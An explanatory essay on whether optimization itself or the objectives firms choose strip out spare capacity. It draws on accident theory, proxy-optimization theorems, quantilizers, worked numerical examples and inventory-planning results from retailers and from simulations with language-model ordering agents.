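# Does optimization remove slack, or do the objectives firms choose?

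## What is slack, and what is the dispute about it?

Slack is capacity, stock, staff, time or cash beyond what normal operation needs. A power grid has slack when plants that could run stand idle on an ordinary afternoon. A hospital with empty beds has slack, and so does a warehouse that holds three weeks' supply of a part that arrives weekly. Slack costs money every day, and on most days nobody uses it. It becomes useful in a storm, an epidemic or a port closure, when the spare plants, beds and stock provide resilience, the ability to keep supplying a good or service through a shock or to restore it quickly.

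Critics accuse planning software, and AI in particular, of removing this slack. The charge is hard to judge because they disagree about the cause. Some blame optimization itself. Others blame the goals people give to optimizing programs, or the competition and finance behind those goals.

A buffer, such as a hospital's backup generator, is slack that someone keeps to absorb a particular kind of shock. Unplanned slack is left over from imperfect planning, and nobody chose it. The line between them can blur. The Drucker Forum's *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management* describes unofficial stockpiles that build up around a factory and carry production through minor supply problems. The workers may well want these stockpiles, even though head office didn't plan them.

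Waste is different from slack. In *The Security Value of Inefficiency* (2020), Schneier, a security technologist, called for more spare capacity in the economy but not for sloppiness. A reader, Sergey Babkin, replied that most inefficiency provides no reserve, because a process that wastes material has already lost it by the time a crisis comes.

An optimizer is a person, firm or program that searches for the option that scores best on a stated objective, the quantity it has to raise or lower. A grid operator's scheduling program might have cost as its objective and look for the cheapest set of power plants that can meet tomorrow's demand. The requirement that supply match demand in every hour is a constraint, a limit that a plan may not break even to cut costs. A hospital might minimize overtime pay while keeping a minimum number of nurses on each ward, and a warehouse might minimize the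 money tied up in stock while filling 98% of orders on time.

Slack can come from a constraint or from the objective. If the hospital adds a rule that four intensive-care beds stay empty, the program will leave four empty however much a full ward would save. It will also leave them empty if the objective includes a high enough penalty for turning a patient away. Without such a rule or penalty, beds would stay empty only by accident.

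Most of the argument concerns tail risk, the risk of rare events with very large losses. There is less dispute about everyday variation because it shows up in a firm's records. A warehouse that regularly runs out of packing tape will soon order more, but a fire at the only factory that makes a part may have no precedent in the records.

### Tight coupling

How much slack matters depends on how fast trouble spreads. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed a theory of accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, used the term "tight coupling" for parts so closely linked that a failure spreads before anyone can act. In a passage reproduced on the website Hidden Cove, he defines it as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items". AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, applies the idea to medicine and finds that only hospitals are tightly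 coupled. A process under way in a hospital has to finish within a certain time, while a clinic can usually rebook.

In the cascading blackout of 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their entire electrical load in about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The causes identified by an expert panel include oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected one after another as voltage rose, but not a shortage of generating capacity (ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, 2026). Slack has to be the kind the system needs, and more idle power plants of the ordinary kind might have done little because the grid was short of ways to control voltage.

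Slack also has to be in the right place. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes air traffic control as a system that its designers deliberately kept loose. Controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited handoffs between them, and they keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake before it matters. The empty air between two planes is slack, and it reduces the number of flights per hour. But extra equipment can also tie parts of a system more tightly together. The same paper describes a near meltdown at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant.

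### Three positions

The engineer Deb Chachra blames optimization itself for the loss of slack. In a passage from *How Infrastructure Works*, quoted in Working Library's *Against optimization*, Chachra writes that "optimizing a system means taking out any slack". Chachra argues that planners can match a system closely to its conditions only if they know those conditions almost perfectly, and that the close match makes the system brittle when conditions change. The sentence before that passage in the book, which Mill (2024) also quotes in *resiliency is not efficient*, lists redundancy and diversity among the things that are not efficient.

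The computer scientist Moshe Vardi reached a similar view from the study of algorithms. Vardi (2020), in *Efficiency vs. Resilience*, complained that the field teaches students to judge an algorithm by the time and storage it uses, and hardly at all by how it copes when something goes wrong. Vardi (2021), in *Engineers and Economists Prize Efficiency, but Nature Favors Resilience*, extended the complaint to the Texas blackouts of that February, the pandemic and the Boeing 737 Max. Vardi (2024), in *Lessons from Texas, COVID-19 and the 737 Max*, added AI research, describing its goal as raising efficiency by reducing human labor. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) treats the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another within milliseconds, as a preview of what more capable AI could do elsewhere. Speed, coupling and optimization all increased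 together in that case, so we can't tell from it which of them did the harm.

Part of this disagreement is about how to define efficiency. Vardi defines it as optimal adaptation to an existing environment. On that definition, efficiency and resilience conflict almost automatically, because a planner who prepares for other environments is no longer optimally adapted to the existing one. But an optimizer can also take future environments into account. Vardi says the engineers of the 737 Max, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor, pushed too hard for fuel savings and an early launch, which made the plane less safe. Someone who blames the choice of objective could agree with that account.

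The second position is that an optimizer keeps whatever counts in its objective and whatever its constraints protect. In textbook inventory theory, for example, a firm sets safety stock by weighing the cost of holding one more unit against the cost of running out. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the corresponding argument about AI. They trace one kind of accident to "effective optimization of an inadequate criterion", where the program successfully pursues an objective that was wrongly specified. They add that an omission from the objective is not dangerous in itself, but becomes dangerous when the highest-scoring plan is one that people would reject if they saw all its consequences (there are proofs about when this happens).

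Chachra's best reply would be that every objective omits some shocks because nobody has thought of them. General-purpose slack, such as cash or idle staff, can help with these shocks. It is hard to see how a planner would work out the value of this slack, though they could still hold some as a matter of policy.

Schneier takes the third position, that firms' objectives could change in principle but competition and finance determine them. He argues that investors have become very good at spotting redundant assets and turning them into money, and that a firm that pays for spare capacity is vulnerable to rivals that do not. His remedies are antitrust enforcement and rules that require particular inefficiencies, as rules already require fire escapes and lifeboats. When every competitor has to bear the expense, it becomes part of the price. Vardi similarly argues that people have to be forced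 to buy car insurance and that markets will not supply resilience unaided. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, also cites market pressure as one reason AI is being coupled to infrastructure so rapidly.

The third position accepts the logic of the second but doubts that it helps much, because anyone can write a better objective, but the firm that adopts it has to pay for it. How often firms face that expense is an empirical question. Sienicki and Sienicki note that competition need not reduce safety, since liability and the commercial benefits of being reliable can push firms to be safer.

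### Ten spare transformers

Large power transformers, which manage voltage on the grid, make a good test case because a utility cannot replace one quickly. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. Utilities could avoid the wait by keeping spares, but *Electricity Grid* (2023), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that cost keeps some from doing so. One transformer can cost $10 million to buy and hundreds of thousands of dollars to move.

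An example with simpler numbers is an invented utility that can hold up to 10 spares, each costing 1 unit of money a year. Each year has a 2% chance of an event, perhaps a severe storm, that requires all 10. Each missing spare then costs society 200 in lost power and its consequences. The utility bears 20 of that, in lost sales and repairs, and its customers and their neighbors bear the other 180.

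A spare's expected saving is the chance of the event times the loss the spare prevents. For the utility, this is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 a year, less than the spare costs, so a program that minimizes the utility's expected cost selects no spares. For society, the saving is 0.02 × 200 = 4 a year, and the same program selects all ten when it minimizes society's expected cost instead.

| Spares held | Expected yearly cost to the utility | Expected yearly cost to society, utility included |
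|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

The all-or-nothing answers come from assuming that every spare is worth the same. In practice the first is probably worth more than the tenth, so a utility might hold two or three, but the gap between the objectives would remain. With these numbers, the utility would start buying spares only if it bore at least a quarter of the loss (50 of the 200).

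The first position is strongest in the middle row. Suppose the utility has unplanned slack in the form of three old transformers that nobody got round to selling. With a better planning program, the utility finds and sells them, which saves it 1.8 a year but leaves society 9 a year worse off. An outside observer would be right to say that optimization removed the slack. Yet if the same program had used society's objective, the utility would have kept the three transformers and bought seven more. Clumsy planning had partly hidden the difference between the utility's objective and society's, and better planning made that difference matter.

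### Missing data

So far the planner has known that the yearly chance is 2%. A real planner would have to estimate it, typically from past records. The chance that a 30-year record contains no such event is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%. Given a record with no events, a program that uses past frequency as its estimate will put both the yearly chance and the saving from a spare at zero, so it will hold no spares even with society's objective.

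This is a real difficulty for the second position, and it gives a concrete example of Chachra's point about near-perfect knowledge. The position can survive it, because a record with no events is weak evidence of safety. For society, spares stop being worthwhile only if the yearly chance of the event falls below half a percent, and a planner would need about 600 years without one to conclude that with 95% confidence. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary year with the event and one without before calculating the frequency. Applied to 30 years without an event, it gives 1 in 32, or about 3%, and at that chance all ten spares are again worthwhile under society's objective. The result therefore depends on how the planner estimates the chance, and the data alone are not enough to determine which method to use.

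The utility can also overestimate the risk. The 30 years have about a 12% chance of containing two or more events. Two would suggest a yearly chance of nearly 7%, high enough for the utility to buy ten spares out of self-interest. Relying on small samples therefore makes slack erratic as well as scarce. These estimates also assume that the true chance stays constant, which is doubtful for storms because the climate is changing.

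### What evidence would favour each position

The strongest evidence for Chachra and Vardi would come from an operator that bears the full cost of its own failures, has a fair idea of how likely they are, and installs a better planning program. If its buffers then fell below the level its own loss figures justify, something about optimizing would be to blame. Finding that unplanned slack disappears at firms that bear a tenth of the damage would be much weaker evidence, since the second position predicts that too.

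The natural test of the second position is to change the objective while keeping the firm and the program the same. If the position is right, spare stock should return once the objective includes a realistic price for shortages. If the stock returned but the damage kept coming from shocks that nobody had priced, Chachra's version would look stronger than it does now.

Evidence for the third would come from the firms and their owners. Buffers might shrink after a takeover or when a cheaper rival arrives, even though the planning software stays the same. A firm might adopt a more cautious objective, then drop it after losing orders or investors. Buffers should also last longer where a rule binds every competitor.

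In real episodes, several things usually change at once, and some shortages of slack have more ordinary causes. When GAO asked utilities about transformers, they called supply the most pressing problem, citing long manufacturing times, too few factories, and scarce labor and materials. A utility may lack spares in 2026 because its order hasn't arrived, even if its objective is sound and its owners are patient.

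## Does a capable optimizer use up every margin its objective leaves out?

In *Of myths and moonshine*, part of an online discussion of AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that people who care about one of those variables may strongly dislike the outcome. If a factory's planning program counts only output, those variables include spare machines, stock and rested staff, and the cheap extreme for each is to have none.

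Russell was right to write "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that his remark is not obviously true when an objective requires only plausible values. For example, a warehouse whose only goal is to fill roughly 98% of its orders could do so with many ordinary levels of stock. By contrast, *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme, and cites linear programming. Linear programming is a planning method for problems in which every cost and limit is a straight-line relation. If a best plan exists, there is normally one at a corner of the region that the limits allow. But a plan at a corner can include slack if a rule requires it, as with the four empty intensive-care beds.

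### A model of incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) puts Russell's worry into a mathematical model. The world has several attributes, and people value more of each. In a factory these might be throughput, spare capacity and the health of the staff. Each attribute has a lower bound. Every attribute also uses up some of a fixed budget, so beyond a certain point more of one means less of another.

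People give the optimizer a proxy, which is a simpler, measurable stand-in for what they want. The proxy rises with the attributes it includes, but it leaves out at least one that people value. The optimizer then changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state. If the factory had settled on a plan with spare capacity above the minimum, it could cut that capacity slightly without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on spare capacity. It could then use the freed resources to increase throughput slightly. The new plan would stay within the resource limit and score higher on the proxy, so the optimizer would not have finished. The same argument applies to any other missing attribute above its lower bound.

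The proof doesn't depend on AI or on how the optimizer searches, so a patient human manager would reach the same final state. The theorem also doesn't show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and note that the final state may be optimal, since people might care so little about an attribute that depleting it is the right choice.

Theorem 2 shows how harmful maximizing the proxy can be. It assumes compactness, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy will end below any given level of true value, however terrible, if the lower bound of a missing attribute is low enough. Where compactness fails, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

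Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends online content. People value four things about it (advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being), but the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimizes, overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes. Early gains are therefore poor evidence that an incomplete objective is safe.

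### Throughput and spare capacity

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth uses a smaller example with two attributes, happiness and beauty. The example works equally well for a factory. Let x be throughput and y spare capacity, both at least zero, and let the true value of a plan be x + y. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of throughput doubles the resources that throughput uses, and the same is true of spare capacity.

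| Spare capacity (y) | Highest affordable throughput (x) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

A planner that maximizes throughput alone chooses the bottom row, giving up the last two units of spare capacity to gain a quarter of a unit of throughput.

Whether this is a loss depends on where the factory started. A factory that started with 3 units of each had a true value of 6, so it ends up 1.75 worse off. A factory that started with 2 of each had a true value of 4, so it gains 0.25, even though it now has no spare capacity. This second factory had been using only 8 of its 20 units of resources, so far below its potential that even a planner with the wrong objective could improve it.

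Now add a floor, a constraint that spare capacity may not fall below 3. The planner raises throughput to 3.58 and stops, for a value of 6.58 against a best possible 6.64. It is still maximizing throughput, and its objective still gives spare capacity no value. The floor doesn't have to be very accurate either. Anything between 2 and 4 leaves a value of at least 6, though a floor of 1 gives only 5.17, which is less than the better-run factory had before anyone optimized it. (Legal minimums for reserves or staffing are floors of this kind.)

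Neth defines the "ideal proxy loss" as the gap between the best possible value and the value that the proxy delivers. Here the gap is about 2.4, which is the most it would be worth giving up to learn the true value and maximize it directly. With the floor at 3, the gap shrinks to 0.06. In this example, someone who knows roughly how much spare capacity to keep would gain little from a better objective.

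Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar result for an optimizer that does not change any attribute its proxy leaves out. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true value. The factory that starts with 3 of each would again reach 6.58, and the one that starts with 2 of each would reach 6. They concede that such an optimizer would be hard to build, because a real system affects a large and unknown set of attributes. The floor avoids this difficulty only because somebody has already thought of spare capacity, so it does not address Chachra's worry about margins that nobody has thought to list.

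### Neth's conditions

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies fail, because it is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the factory example satisfies it, yet the factory that starts with 2 of each ends up better off. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if the lower bound is low enough, and here a bound of zero limits the damage. This objection matters a good deal for slack, since a hospital cannot have fewer than zero empty beds. A backlog of postponed repairs, however, can grow for decades, so it looks more like the bottomless attribute that Theorem 2 needs.

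Compactness is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that maps every value to between 0 and 1. The ranking of plans stays the same, and a throughput planner makes the same mistake as before. But compactness now fails because every state scores above zero, however depleted, so no direction becomes undesirable enough to satisfy the condition. The condition also ignores the attributes' lower bounds.

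Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every best feasible state, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy puts every missing attribute at its lower bound, so a proxy maximizer cannot reach a best state if Minimal Balance holds. The factory meets this condition because its best plan has 3.32 units of spare capacity.

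Actual Balance holds when some attribute the proxy omits is above its bound today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its bound is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they are now. The factory with 3 of each satisfies Actual Balance because its value of 6 is higher than anything it could achieve without spare capacity, but the factory with 2 of each does not.

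Neither condition always holds. If the resource limit were x + y ≤ 5 and throughput were worth twice as much as spare capacity, the best plan would have no spare capacity, and a throughput planner would find it. (Neth gives a similar case with x and y swapped.) Balance is worthwhile in the main example because each extra unit of throughput uses more of the resource than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise trace overoptimization to further increases in an attribute bringing less benefit or requiring more resources.

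Actual Balance seems the more useful condition for an argument about slack, because people can debate whether a particular system's present arrangement is better than the best one with no margin. Neth finds the condition plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded and there is usually some reason for the way things are. That is easier to believe about a power grid that engineers have adjusted for decades than about a warehouse full of stock that nobody can account for.

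### Margins that survive

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that cutting slack makes room for more of what the proxy counts, but sometimes it leaves room for less. strategy+business' *Cut Your Company’s Fat but Keep Some Slack* describes St. John's Regional Health Center, a Missouri hospital whose operating rooms were full in 2002. Emergencies made up about a fifth of the load, and each one displaced scheduled surgery. Doctors often waited hours to perform two-hour procedures and sometimes operated at 2 a.m. An outside adviser told the hospital to leave one room unused.

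A program that maximized completed operations, and had a good model of how emergencies arrive, could reach the same recommendation even if its objective didn't include slack. But it would keep only as much slack as helped it complete more operations. A throughput objective therefore preserves buffers against everyday trouble but not against tail risk. In the factory example, suppose the first unit of spare capacity prevents enough ordinary breakdowns to add half a unit of throughput, and any more helps only in a disaster. The planner now keeps 1 unit instead of none, but the best amount is still 3.32.

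Slack also survives if removing it saves nothing. If a utility owns three old transformers that no one will buy, and they stand on land with no other use, scrapping them does not improve any proxy measure.

Theorem 1 describes where optimization ends but not how long it takes to get there, a limit Neth acknowledges. Any result about speed would need further assumptions about how the optimizer moves. A planner that began with 3 of each might use its idle resources first, reach a value of 6.58, and stay there for years before it found the trades that do damage. So we can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular grid or hospital has already lost too much.

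The basic model contains no uncertainty, which is awkward because slack exists to deal with uncertainty. Neth suggests reading each attribute as an expected amount, and the results still hold on that reading. But expected amounts leave out correlation. A hospital's backup generators are worth much less than their average availability suggests if they are in a basement that floods in the same storm that cuts the main supply.

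Neth's preferred remedy is "chill optimization", in which people maximize the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy. They only need to notice whether true value is rising or falling, not measure it. Tail risk makes even that hard. When a factory trades spare capacity for throughput, its output figures improve and in most years nothing goes wrong, so the signal to stop might be the disaster itself. Neth accepts that the effects of optimizing a proxy may be delayed and that people often can't tell when a proxy is failing.

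Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people revise the proxy as the world changes. When the factory has 4 units of throughput and 2 of spare capacity, a small amount of resources adds four times as much value when put into spare capacity as when put into throughput, so the target should change. They prove that regular revision can keep improving true value if the optimizer wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the people supervising it. Neth objects that this requires measuring how much each attribute matters, and people use proxies largely because they can't do that. Still, the condition about speed is sensible for any firm that replaces an annual planning meeting with software that replans every night.

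### When the planner improves and the objective does not

The best case for blaming optimization itself starts with the fact that most planners have never come near the limit in Theorem 1. A firm can keep plenty of slack for decades because it plans poorly, like the utility that had not got round to selling its old transformers, and then lose that slack when a better planner pursues the same objective.

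The standard account of this kind of slack comes from Richard Cyert and James March's 1963 book on how firms make decisions. Suzuki quotes a definition of organizational slack as the gap between the resources an organization has and the payments it must make to keep its members cooperating. Pitelis (2007), in *A Note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*, explains why such a gap would persist. Managers have limited information and limited ability to calculate, so they set targets and try to meet them instead of searching for the best possible plan. Departments also bargain with one another over resources. The pressure eases when business is good, and Cyert and March write that "success tends to breed slack".

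People can draw on this slack in a crisis even though nobody planned it. The sociologist Erhard Friedberg, writing for the Drucker Forum, gives the example of French public hospitals during the Covid pandemic. Experts feared that the caseload would overwhelm the hospitals, but staff found reserves in the energy they normally put into daily work and in the time they saved once higher management and its paperwork were gone from the site. It would be hard to list such reserves in an objective or set a minimum for them.

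In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966), the economist Harvey Leibenstein collected evidence that firms often fall far short of what they could do, and he called this shortfall X-inefficiency. Much of the evidence came from International Labour Organization missions to factories in Asia and Israel. The advisers moved machines, changed working methods and controlled waste, generally without new capital, and the cost per unit often fell by more than 25%. In one Israeli refrigerator plant, it fell by 43%. Leibenstein concluded that firms do not search for information as effectively as they could.

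Leibenstein admitted that these factories were not necessarily typical, and Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, describes a "firestorm of criticism" of the idea, with the economist George Stigler at the forefront. Some of what the advisers removed was also waste and not slack, which complicates using the figures in an argument about resilience. But Leibenstein also reports that adversity often pushes firms to cut costs using knowledge they already have, with some success. A firm that has never looked hard for savings therefore has some in reserve for a bad year, which it would not have if it had already found them all.

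When members of the missions returned to some of the factories in India and Pakistan after a year or more, they found the old methods in use again. Unplanned slack can evidently grow back once the pressure to remove it ends. Planning software might prevent that, since it can keep running every night after the consultants leave.

Better planning would not remove all slack. Pitelis describes the economist Edith Penrose's view that firms always have some unused resources, partly because some resources can't be bought in fractions. A factory that needs one and a half cranes has to buy two. In Penrose's account, the half-idle crane also gives managers a reason to expand, because using its spare hours costs almost nothing. A more capable planner may therefore fill those hours with new orders, leaving the factory bigger but no better protected.

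In the factory example, strengthening the planner without changing its objective can lower the true value from 6.58 to 4.25. Changing the objective to x + y, with the planner at full strength, raises it to 6.64. People who could repair the objective would therefore have no reason to weaken the planner, and the case for blaming optimization depends on whether they can repair it in time.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI can't fully translate what they want into a formal objective. Even with a perfect objective, training would fall short because a finite sample of data leaves out situations that matter, as it does for the utility with 30 quiet years on record. Since nobody can tell in advance at what point more optimization starts to do harm, the paper concludes that optimization itself needs a limit.

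The reasoning applies to slack up to a point. Much of the support for its conclusion comes from the risk that people will irreversibly lose control of AI systems, whereas a hospital that has cut too many nurses can hire again, if slowly. The uncertainty that justifies a limit on optimization also makes the limit hard to set. If nobody knows where the harm begins, a limit might come too late to prevent it, or so early that it gives up large gains for nothing. A floor looks like the better tool for a margin that people can name, such as spare beds.

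### Quantilizers

One proposal for margins that people cannot name is to limit how hard the optimizer selects. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the quantilizer, an idea by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a list of possible actions weighted by, for example, how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by their score on the objective, then picks at random from the top 10%, or some other chosen fraction. It therefore takes a good action that a person might well have chosen, rather than the highest-scoring one, as a maximizer would.

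Suppose a factory's managers would strip out all spare capacity in 1 of 1,000 plans. That plan has an expected damage of 500, and the other 999 have none. Picking one of the managers' plans at random gives an expected damage of 0.5. A maximizer always picks the stripped plan, because it has the highest throughput, so its expected damage is 500. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of plans by throughput picks the stripped plan 1 time in 100, so its expected damage is 5.

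That is ten times the managers' figure, and Taylor proved that the ratio can't be higher. Restricting the choice to the top tenth makes any given plan at most ten times as likely as before, so the expected damage can be at most ten times as high. The limit is 100 times for the top 1%. The guarantee covers any kind of damage, including kinds that nobody thought to put in the objective. No other method with the same guarantee scores better on the objective.

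Quantilizing is a formal version of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. Cyert and March's managers did much the same because they lacked the information to do better, whereas a quantilizer does it deliberately and gives up some performance even when the objective is complete. In the factory example, with x + y as the objective, it would usually fall short of 6.64.

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and a small calculation suggests why. Suppose a disaster happens only if three departments strip their margins at the same time, and each department's managers would do so in 1 plan out of 1,000. If the departments act independently, all three would do so together one time in a billion. If each department uses its own quantilizer, each one's chance can rise tenfold and the chance of all three a thousandfold. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*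 extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm showing that computing the resulting policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

Choosing the base distribution is a harder problem. The guarantee limits expected damage to a multiple of what the base distribution would cause, so it is useful only if ordinary practice is fairly safe. If managers across an industry already choose stripped plans half the time, copying them brings expected damage of 250, and a limit of ten times that is worthless. The top tenth of plans by throughput would probably all be stripped, so the quantilizer would choose a stripped plan every time, as a maximizer would.

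## What do automated planners now in use do with buffers?

The clearest field results come from online retailers, several of which now use software that learns from past sales to reorder stock. By October 2025, Alibaba was using one learned planner for every product whose stock it manages on its shopping site Tmall, covering over a million product-warehouse pairs.

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an objective that combines the stockout rate (the share of days on which a product sells out) and turnover time (roughly how long a unit stays in the warehouse before it sells). Managers set business targets, which the system turns into weights on the two measures. In one set of tests, a 1% cut in the stockout rate counted for about as much as a two-day cut in turnover time.

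*Deep Inventory Management* (2022) describes an earlier trial at Amazon of a different learned planner. At both companies, stock fell and shortages did not noticeably rise.

| Trial | Change in stock | Change in shortages | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, July 2024, a tenth of imported products | 9.5 fewer days in storage | Stockout rate down 0.83% | The other imported products, before and after |
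| Alibaba, April 2025, imported products | 1 fewer day | No clear change | A simulation of the old planners |
| Alibaba, April 2025, domestic products | 2 fewer days | No clear change | A simulation of the old planners |
| Amazon, 2022 | About 12% less stock | No significant change in revenue | Products outside the trial |

The first row makes the planner look better than it usually is, because Alibaba picked products whose stock had plenty of room for improvement. The April 2025 figures are probably a better guide to its general effect.

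These retailers already used automated planners and wanted to hold less stock, so better software seems to explain much of the cut. It found stock that did little to prevent ordinary stockouts, much as the utility's better program found three old transformers to sell. But the objective determined which stock looked unnecessary. An average stockout rate is the same whether a hundred products sell out on a hundred different days or all on one day, although the second case is much more like a disaster.

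The planner also has little chance to learn about disasters. Alibaba aims to retrain it every six weeks or so on the latest 90 days of data, and an event with a 2% yearly chance has only about a 0.5% chance of falling in that window. Training assumes that each delivery takes a fixed time. Xie and colleagues warn that such a planner may hold too little stock if delivery times are highly random, as they would be when a port closes. In their longest comparison, turnover time was 20% lower in July and August 2025 than a year earlier, but those are calm months for Tmall, so the result is little evidence of how the planner handles shocks.

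Alibaba estimates that the planner removed 350 million yuan of stock, which saves about 13 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. Counting only that saving, the stock would have been worth keeping if it prevented a loss of more than 130 million yuan once a decade. Nobody has published an estimate of whether it would have prevented such a loss.

Amazon's researchers later extended their method to perishable goods and to buying from two suppliers, among other standard problems, in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025). The planner still learns only from historical information.

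No retailer seems to have published results from running the same planner with and without the stockout term, which would be the most useful comparison. Comparable field results for staff or spare capacity are also missing, so the evidence from real operations covers only stock in ordinary times.

### The price of running out

For the missing test, theory predicts that a planner that minimizes cost will add stock until the chance of running short falls to h/(b + h), where h is the cost of holding a unit for a day and b is the cost of being a unit short for a day. If the chance of needing one more unit is p, that unit saves b with probability p and wastes h with probability 1 − p, so it is worth holding as long as p is greater than h/(b + h).

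*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) simulates a supply chain where b is twice h, so the rule allows a shortage about a third of the time. Customers want between 0 and 8 units a day, and orders take four days to arrive. For that demand, the rule gives roughly these safety stocks.

| Shortage cost, as a multiple of holding cost | Accepted chance of running short | Safety stock (units) |
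|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None, and no reason to order |
| 2 | 33% | 2 |
| 19 | 5% | 8.5 |
| 99 | 1% | 12 |

A three-day port closure in this simulation holds back about 12 units, so only the buffer in the last row would roughly cover it. Every row uses the same program. It holds no buffer when the shortage penalty is removed and holds one again when the penalty is high enough, even though its inputs include no information about ports.

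The simulated chain runs from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. Joo and colleagues first used a standard formula to place orders. The cheapest settings for normal weather gave each company after the factory a safety stock of 4 units, or one day's demand. This is more than the 2 in the table because suppliers sometimes deliver late. A three-day closure then raised the chain's total cost by 19%, from 594 to 709.

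They also tried an ordering rule that an earlier researcher had fitted to human players. It orders erratically and builds up much more stock. This unplanned slack did absorb the shock, since the same closure added only 34, or 2.5%, to the chain's cost. But the chain cost 1,336 even without a closure, more than twice as much as the lean chain, so its owner would pay about 740 more to save about 80 in a closure. If shortages cost far more than the simulation assumes, as they might for a medicine, the extra stock could be worth its cost.

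Joo and colleagues varied the shortage cost for the formula. When a typhoon warning put the chance of a closure at 50%, one version of the formula had the importer add 6 units, half of what a closure would hold back. On average, the extra units cost slightly more than they saved at the original shortage cost, but paid for themselves when that cost was doubled. This is close to the comparison missing from the field, though it was done only in simulation and with a simple formula as the planner.

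### Language models in charge of ordering

Joo and colleagues then replaced the formula with language models and told them to minimize total cost across the chain. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol, all at a low reasoning setting. None of the models removed all the buffers. In normal weather their chains cost between 4% and 77% more than the formula's, and the two Claude chains were the most expensive, mainly because they held more stock.

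That stock helped when the port closed without an early warning. The closure added about 15 to the cost of each Claude chain, 37 to Sol's and 47 to Terra's, compared with 55 for the formula on the same customer demand. Terra, which came closest to the formula's cost under normal conditions, had the least protection of the models. Later models may lose this accidental protection if they get better at minimizing the stated cost, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

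The models were instructed to cut cost, but they overspent on buffers when warned of a typhoon. The warning raised the average cost of all four models' chains, though the rise was statistically clear only for Opus (62) and Sonnet (169). Terra's extra orders were about the size of the expected loss, but the other three models ordered roughly two to three times as much. Their retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although the port does not supply them directly. In the formula's chain, buffers at every company drew stock away from the importer before the closure, and a closure then cost 78 more than it would have without any preparation.

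*MANGO Arena* (2026), another simulated supply chain, includes a fire at a supplier. Every model filled at least 94% of customer demand in every game. But in five of six combinations of model and condition, the chain as a whole scored lower than under simple scripted rules. The models tended to order nothing for a while and then order in large lots, although ordering had no fixed cost.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, come nearest to testing the instruction separately from the model. They used the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order every week. When they replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction that spelled out the trade-off, to minimize a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, costs fell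 by 44% for GPT-4o mini and 33% for GPT-4.1 mini, both older models. More advanced models did about as well with either wording. Because shortages cost money under both instructions, the experiment does not show what the models would do if shortages cost nothing.

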